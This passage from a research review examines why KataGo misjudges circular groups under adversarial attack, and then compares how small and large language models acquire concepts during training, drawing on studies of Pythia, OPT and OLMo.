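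The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training and more search makes a program harder to beat. But they show that an attacker's success depends heavily on whether it can adapt. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The final attacker still won 42% of its games, though it was trained with about a quarter as much computation as the network it beat.

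The defences made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that had access only to the final network from the nine rounds. This attacker won 81% of its games when that network used 512 trials per move, but only 4% at 4,096 trials. The original attack on the unrepaired KataGo had generalised quickly to deeper search.

KataGo's December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to circles. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier board position, and the network sometimes gave away two stones because it failed to account for the consequences of this rule. An attacker that exploited the mistake won 91% of its games at 512 trials per move, though deeper search helped KataGo more here than it did with circles. The network made this mistake even though it had some of the information it needed, since one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

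Newer work shows no sign of a complete fix. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as an example of weaknesses in Go programs, although it doesn't test them again. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a Go network withstanding a newly trained attacker, so the question is still open and the 2024 results remain the best evidence.

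Choosing the starting positions can still help with ordinary play. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* continued the main network's training on small boards, using games that began from many different positions. According to KataGo's release notes, these included blind spots that people had identified by hand. The resulting network was much stronger on small boards than the main networks. The notes don't separate the effect of varied starting positions from that of several extra months of training on one board size.

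Evaluations of unusual positions can also keep changing after the common ones have settled. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most openings considered drawn on small boards stayed that way, while evaluations of some other variations changed sharply from the 2024 version. But an opening book depends heavily on search, so these changes don't show that a network was still learning.

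### Does the network's design cause the error?

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to travel through many layers. Wu suggested an explanation based on this design in a comment on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He thinks KataGo learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties to the total it receives.

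Passing totals along a chain works when the chain has ends, because the totals stop there. In a closed ring, a total can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again. If the ring has six liberties, the count could reach 12 after two circuits, and the network would evaluate a group in danger as safe. Small rings cause no trouble, because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea, but he had not found the counting procedure inside the network.

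A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly, so it doesn't have to pass totals along a chain. Tseng and colleagues trained one only on games it played against itself, and it also misjudged circular groups, even on 11-by-11 boards. They conclude that convolution isn't the cause and that self-play is a likely cause. A transformer could still learn a similar shortcut, so their result is stronger evidence against Wu's account of the architecture than against his idea of a faulty counting rule.

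Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reached a more favourable result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on the same million human games for the same number of steps. Each network then played the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained circular patterns. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%.

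Both networks had the same training data, so the number of exposures alone can't explain this difference. But the attacker did not adapt to either network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the unadapted attacker but 78% to a retrained one, so the mixed network may be no safer against an attacker trained to beat it.

The mixed network also still judged the circular groups poorly. Ju and colleagues had each network predict who would own the stones at the end of the game, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. By this measure, the mixed network no longer made the convolutional network's confident errors, but on average it did no better than if it had always predicted 0, meaning undecided, which would give an error of 1.

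Ju and colleagues found a similar gap on the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a stone far away. A probe on the convolutional network predicted the outcome correctly for 59% of ladders, compared with 80% for a probe on the mixed network. Beginners learn about ladders early, and Ju and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million of them from the human games, so rarity alone can't explain the convolutional network's difficulty. The scores understate what the probes could recover, because they counted uncertain answers as wrong.

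### Too few exposures or the wrong rule?

A network may misjudge circular groups because it has seen too few of them, or because it has learned a rule that works on almost every group but fails on circular ones. Wu estimates that large circular groups whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A rule that fails only on those groups adds very little to the training loss, while a correct rule would take up more of the network's capacity. More self-play of the usual kind would therefore leave the error in place under either explanation.

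Small edits to a position help distinguish between the explanations. Wu reports that the misjudgement consistently disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. KataGo's errors depend on whether the group links back to itself, whereas unfamiliarity alone should produce errors that depend on many features of the position.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few groups of them differed strongly at layer 26. KataGo's extra training on circular positions changed the same activations in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This links those activations to the error, though it doesn't show what they compute.

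The speed with which extra training worked suggests that KataGo had misjudged circular positions because it had seen too few of them. Two months after it began starting a few tenths of a percent of its games from such positions, Wu saw large changes in its predictions for many of them, and it was still improving, though some cases seemed harder to learn than others. If the network had been unable to change its faulty rule, no amount of this data would have helped.

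However, the network did not generalise well from those positions to new ones. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of KataGo's games were against an attacker that exploited circular groups, at least 180 times the natural rate on Wu's estimate. The next attackers to beat it changed the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these differences minor, and the correct defence is about equally easy in each case. A general shortage of circular groups in training can't explain the remaining failures.

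A network could still miss a rare situation if it saw too few examples of each variant. The Go network played one attacker at a time, and each attacker tended to repeat a single pattern, so many of the attacks it saw were alike. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. In their experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited the variety they could provide.

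The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Circular groups were rare enough for a faulty rule to survive, and extra examples corrected it mainly for rings that resembled them. Researchers could test this by training a network on rings of many sizes, positions and interiors while leaving some types out. If the network also improves on the types left out, it lacked varied examples. If it improves only on the types it was trained on, it is learning exceptions to its old rule.

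An ordinary probe for the number of liberties would probably miss this kind of error, because a random set of 30,000 positions, each from a different game, would contain fewer than 30 large circular groups in doubt.

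## Do larger models go on acquiring concepts after smaller ones have settled?

KataGo's trouble with circular groups shows that a network can train for a long time and still miss a rare situation. A network may also miss rare situations because it is too small to store them. Researchers have compared small and large language models throughout training, and the larger ones nearly always end up better. It is less clear whether the larger models keep learning after the small ones stop or are ahead from the start.

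### Four accounts

1. The early-finish account: larger models reach the same solution as smaller ones, but sooner, and then stop. Late in training, a large model should change less than a small one.
2. The capacity account: small models stop because they are full, and larger ones continue into rarer concepts. The gap between them should open late and consist mostly of rare cases.
3. The convergence account: models of all sizes arrive at similar representations, so late changes only refine what they share. Separately trained models should grow more alike, especially the large ones.
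4. The data account: a model learns what its data shows it often enough, whatever its size. More data should help models of every size.

Few researchers hold any of these views in pure form. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) comes closest to the early-finish account. It reports that the layers of larger models settle earlier, but doesn't claim that these models stop learning. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) argues for a version of the capacity account, in which the layers of small models are too narrow.

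The convergence account comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that models with different designs and training objectives develop similar representations as they grow, because they all learn about the same world. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* supports the data account. It found that the number of exposures predicted which kinds of fact a model represented in a simple form, at both early and late checkpoints.

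### When would a difference in size appear?

The earlier example of rare situations can make the capacity and data accounts precise. In that example, a network learns a situation after 100 exposures, and the number of situations learned grows with the square root of the number of training examples. Suppose a small model has room for 200 situations and a large one for 2,000, and each learns the most common ones first until it is full.

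| Training examples | Small model: situations learned | Accuracy | Large model: situations learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78 | 99.2% | 78 | 99.2% |
| 6.6 million | 200 | 99.70% | 200 | 99.70% |
| 66 million | 200 | 99.70% | 633 | 99.90% |
| 660 million | 200 | 99.70% | 2,000 | 99.97% |
| 6.6 billion | 200 | 99.70% | 2,000 | 99.97% |

Up to 6.6 million examples, the two models are indistinguishable, and only more data would help either of them. Between 6.6 million and about 660 million examples, the large model is still limited by data and learns another 1,800 situations, while the small model has reached its capacity and gains nothing. A researcher who stopped after 5 million examples could conclude that size makes no difference. Even at the end, the average scores differ by less than 0.3 points.

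Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) found a very similar pattern in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks that differed only in width, the number of values in each layer, on data that mostly did not repeat. Early in training, the networks had nearly identical losses and gave similar predictions on individual test inputs. On harder tasks, the narrower networks later fell behind, the narrowest first. A width of 128 was enough to match the widest networks on a simple image task for a whole pass through five million images, while matching them on Wikipedia text took a width of about 4,000.

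Vyas and colleagues tested whether the narrow networks fell behind only because of random variation by averaging the outputs of several narrow networks with different random starts. The average still did worse than a single wide network, so random variation was not the only cause. Unlike the small model in the example, the narrow networks fell behind gradually and never stopped learning. The close match early in training depended on µP, a scheme that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to a network's width. In model families trained without µP, size could make a difference much earlier.

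### The same path, followed further

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. They tracked the perplexity of each token in a set of held-out texts. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model gave the token a probability of one in eight. For each token, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity at the later checkpoints to see whether the model's prediction was still improving or getting worse. A token counted as settled if it showed neither trend and its perplexity started and ended within 5% of its average.

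Tokens that had settled after 10% of training in the model with 1.3 billion parameters had also settled in the larger models, but the smaller models were still improving on many of the tokens that had settled in the largest. Most settled tokens were prepositions, determiners and punctuation. On some tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept getting worse, while larger models got worse and then better.

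Xia and colleagues also generated text by choosing, at each step, from the tokens to which the model with 125 million weights gave a higher probability than the model with 30 billion did. The resulting text was grammatical but made little sense. In one passage, the narrator wakes a sleeping husband and finds that the narrator is still asleep.

The final 125-million model necessarily assigned such text a higher probability than the final 30-billion model did, because the researchers produced the text to meet that condition. They did not use the 1.3-billion model to produce it, so that model's checkpoints are more informative. The 1.3-billion model's probability for the text first rose and later fell, whereas the 125-million model's never began to fall. This is good evidence for the capacity account, because the small model stopped at a stage that the larger ones passed through.

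The accuracy of OPT models on 74 BIG-Bench tasks depended mostly on their perplexity. At equal perplexity, models of different sizes did about equally well, so a large model partway through training performed much like a small one at the end. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), however, larger models did better on other tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and later checkpoints tended to do better than earlier ones even after the loss had converged. These differences showed up mainly when the loss was close to the lowest possible value. The OPT models were probably further from that point, so the two findings may be compatible.

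In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 model checkpoints with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting how often a word follows the n − 1 words before it. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights and included two designs that are not transformers. All the models' predictions first resembled plain word frequencies, then probabilities based on one preceding word, then on two, and so on.

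Larger models later moved further from the simplest word counts. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may need to keep relying on these counts, while larger ones can learn more complex relations between words. This again fits the capacity account, but n-grams are a coarse guide to concepts, because two models could move equally far from word counts and have learned different things.

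### Do larger models settle sooner?

Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared the activations at each checkpoint with those at the last one, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their measure was centred kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where A and B hold the activations for the same tokens at the two checkpoints, after subtracting the averages, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets of activations match and 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores rotations, so it does not count the kind of drift that leaves a network's output unchanged.

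After 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had an average CKA of 0.8 for one of the two main components of its layers and 0.7 for the other. In the two smallest models, the figures were around 0.5. Early layers settled before late ones in models of every size. The larger models were ahead because more of their late layers settled early in training.

These results support the early-finish account, but CKA could miss the changes that the capacity account predicts. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so a new feature that responds only to rare inputs would hardly affect it. The comparison also uses the final checkpoint as the standard, so if a small model's layers deteriorate late in training, its earlier checkpoints will seem unfinished even if the layers had settled long before.

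*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found a different timing using probes. It tested for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment, in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size. At every size, probe scores began to rise near step 1,000 and climbed quickly until about step 10,000. For most properties they then stayed flat, except in the smaller models. Larger models levelled off at higher scores, but not sooner.

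Van der Wal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that several circuits (groups of components that together carry out a particular operation) formed in Pythia models between about 2 and 10 billion tokens into training, regardless of model size. So for common linguistic abilities, larger models are ahead by the time the plateau begins, but they finish learning at about the same point in training as smaller ones.

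A falling learning rate probably did not cause this plateau, although it may have caused AlphaZero's. Pythia's learning rate fell slowly over 143,000 steps and was still close to its maximum at step 10,000. The schedule seems to have affected how fast the probes' directions changed, however. The angle between probes from consecutive checkpoints was largest early in training and fell to about 20 degrees by the end.

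The seven properties are too common to test the capacity account properly, because a larger model could learn many rare concepts while its part-of-speech score stayed flat. Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's features kept changing after its accuracy on grammar had levelled off, which is one reason to doubt that larger models stop acquiring concepts.

### Why do small models get worse late in training?

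Godey and colleagues found that the performance of small models eventually declines during training, whereas it would level off if the models had only run out of capacity. They measured the loss of Pythia models on 50,000 tokens from the training data. In models with up to 410 million weights, the loss fell and later rose. The table compares the best checkpoint of Pythia-160M with the final one.

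| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Choosing the right ending for a story (StoryCloze) | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-Easy) | 46.5% | 43.2% |

The decline appears in more than one run. Van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy drop between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they trained except 410 million weights. The drop was largest in the smallest models.

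Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. If the representation were a single number, each token's score would be a fixed multiple of it, and the model could not raise one score without changing all the others in a fixed proportion. With d numbers, the scores can vary more independently, but the scores for about 50,000 tokens still depend on only those d numbers.

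To find out how many dimensions a model's representations need, the researchers froze several larger models and trained new output layers that could use only a limited number of independent directions. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 directions, whatever the model's size. Pythia models with 160 million weights or fewer have representations with fewer than 1,000 dimensions. Late in these small models' training, their final representations of different tokens suddenly began to point in similar directions, at about the time their performance dropped.

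This is evidence of a limit that depends on size, but it differs somewhat from the limit in the capacity account. A narrow output layer restricts how a model turns its representations into predictions, but it doesn't show how many concepts the model can hold. A probe on a middle layer might still find a concept after the predictions have become worse. The link with width also depends partly on when loss rises. Pythia-410M has 1,024 numbers in each representation, slightly more than the threshold, but its loss rose late in training too.

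### Is size or data the limit?

Godey and colleagues also fitted a standard formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and its training length:

loss = A/N^0.246 + B/T^0.28 + E

N is the number of weights and T is the number of training tokens. The constants are A = 119, B = 411 and E = 1.69. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The first term is the loss added by limited size, and the second is the loss added by limited data. For Pythia models, which trained on about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives these added losses.

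| Number of weights | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.40 | 0.25 |

On these figures, limited size adds more to the loss than limited data does, even for the largest Pythia model. This split is approximate, because the researchers fitted only A and its exponent and took the other values from an earlier study. The formula adds separate terms for size and data, so under it doubling the data lowers the loss by about 0.04 at every model size, and small models never stop benefiting from more data.

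The small models' final loss was on average 8% higher than the formula predicts from the larger models. Even their best checkpoints were about 4% above the prediction, though Godey and colleagues expected some gap there because the learning rate had not finished falling. Small models therefore seem to reach a limit that the smooth formula doesn't account for.

Size may also affect how much a model learns from each exposure. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tests linear formulas on 25 kinds of fact, or relations. The researchers use each formula to edit the representation of a subject, such as a country, and check whether the model's answer changes to the intended one. They call a relation nearly perfectly linear if the edit works more than 90% of the time.

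OLMo-7B reached this standard once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, while OLMo-1B needed about 4,000. If the same ratio held in the worked example, the small model would have learned half as many situations as the large one at every training length, and it could always match the large one by training on four times as much data. If only the small model plateaued late in training, that would support the capacity account instead.

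The evidence on exposures covers only three models, and the paper warns against firm conclusions about size. GPT-J is nearly as large as OLMo-7B but needed about 2,000 shared appearances, twice as many as OLMo-7B. The two models trained on different data, so factors other than size can affect the threshold.

### Do models grow more alike?

If models converge on similar representations, separate training runs should also come to make similar predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this with five runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For each context, they compared the probabilities that two runs gave to every possible next token:

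KL = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s))

where p(s) and q(s) are the two runs' probabilities for token s. The result is zero if the runs agree completely. For example, if one run gives two possible tokens 80% and 20% and another gives them 50% each, it is 0.19.

The runs grew more alike until about step 256, while they were all learning the same word frequencies. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways, and after that they slowly became more alike again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged at all and ended about as far apart as they had begun.

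The runs also converged unevenly across words. They came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they ended up less alike than before training. That comparison exaggerates the divergence, because untrained models give every token nearly the same probability and so agree before they have learned anything. Still, the runs agreed least on rare words, where the capacity account predicts most of the late learning. If each run treats rare words differently, late learning about them does more than refine a solution that the runs share.

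Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. So two runs' probabilities can become more similar while their top answers still differ on many questions.

Li, Ma and colleagues tested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. In each model, they kept the image encoder fixed and trained the predictor. They varied the encoder between models and measured how similar the predictors' representations were. For each scene, they listed the k scenes with the most similar representations in each of two models. The similarity score was the share of the k scenes that appeared on both lists.

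During the first ten passes through the training data, models with different transformer encoders mostly became more similar to a reference model, while a model with a convolutional encoder remained much less similar to it. At around passes 20, 30 and 50, the models ranked in broadly the same order of similarity, but similarity rose for some models and tasks, fell for others and stayed flat for the rest.

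However, Li and colleagues compared even the late checkpoints with a reference model from the tenth pass. Two models could have kept growing more alike while both moved away from that reference. The experiment also provides little evidence about size, because it mainly varied the type of encoder and kept the predictor's design the same.

As a stricter test, they joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. One combination solved 90% of the tasks in a maze. Another combination, in a different environment, solved none, mainly because one of the two original models was weak there, they suggest. Even if all models converged for typical inputs, a larger one could still have learned rare cases that a smaller one had not.

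### What makes model sizes hard to compare?

One difficulty is that models trained on the same number of tokens may be at very different stages of training relative to their size. With 300 billion tokens, the smallest Pythia model gets about 21,000 tokens per weight and the largest about 25. The OPT models range from 2,400 tokens per weight for the smallest to 1.7 for the largest. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data, and their result implies roughly 20 tokens per weight.

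A large model that is still improving at the end of such a run may therefore just be less far along in its learning. Xia and colleagues found that, with the same amount of training computation, smaller OPT models generally did better on the BIG-Bench tasks than larger ones, and took this as a sign that the larger ones had more left to learn. A fairer test of the capacity account would train both models until extra data stops helping the small one.

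Learning-rate schedules cause a similar problem. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run can look worse than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. The OPT models also differed in batch size and total steps, so models trained on equal amounts of text had received different numbers of weight updates.

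Probes on larger models also tend to have more weights, so they may score higher even if the concept is no better represented. A yes/no probe on a layer with 2,560 numbers has five times as many weights as one on a layer with 512. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore used probes with a penalty for complexity. They also calculated how compactly each probe could encode the labels and compared the result with that of a probe on the untrained model.

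By this second measure, models of all sizes ended up with similar results on grammatical properties. On properties of meaning, such as names and sentiment, models with more than 100 million weights did 5 to 10 percentage points better than smaller ones. The probe may therefore account for some of the larger models' advantage in raw grammar scores, but it doesn't as easily explain their advantage on meaning. If names are difficult because many are rare, this result fits the capacity account.

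Chance differences between runs can also look like effects of size. Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights had spikes in their loss and performed clearly worse than the others by the end of training. Many comparisons use a single run at each size, so one unlucky run could distort the trend.

Few studies follow the same concepts across both model size and training time. Van der Wal and colleagues cover five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. Wang and colleagues' study of Concept Energy covers 12 concepts in two sizes of Pythia. Xia and colleagues go up to 175 billion weights, but they track tokens and tasks instead of concepts inside the model. The experiments on linear formulas come closest to testing the effect of rarity, using two sizes of OLMo at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. However, they average results over each kind of fact, which can hide what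 happens to the rarest facts.
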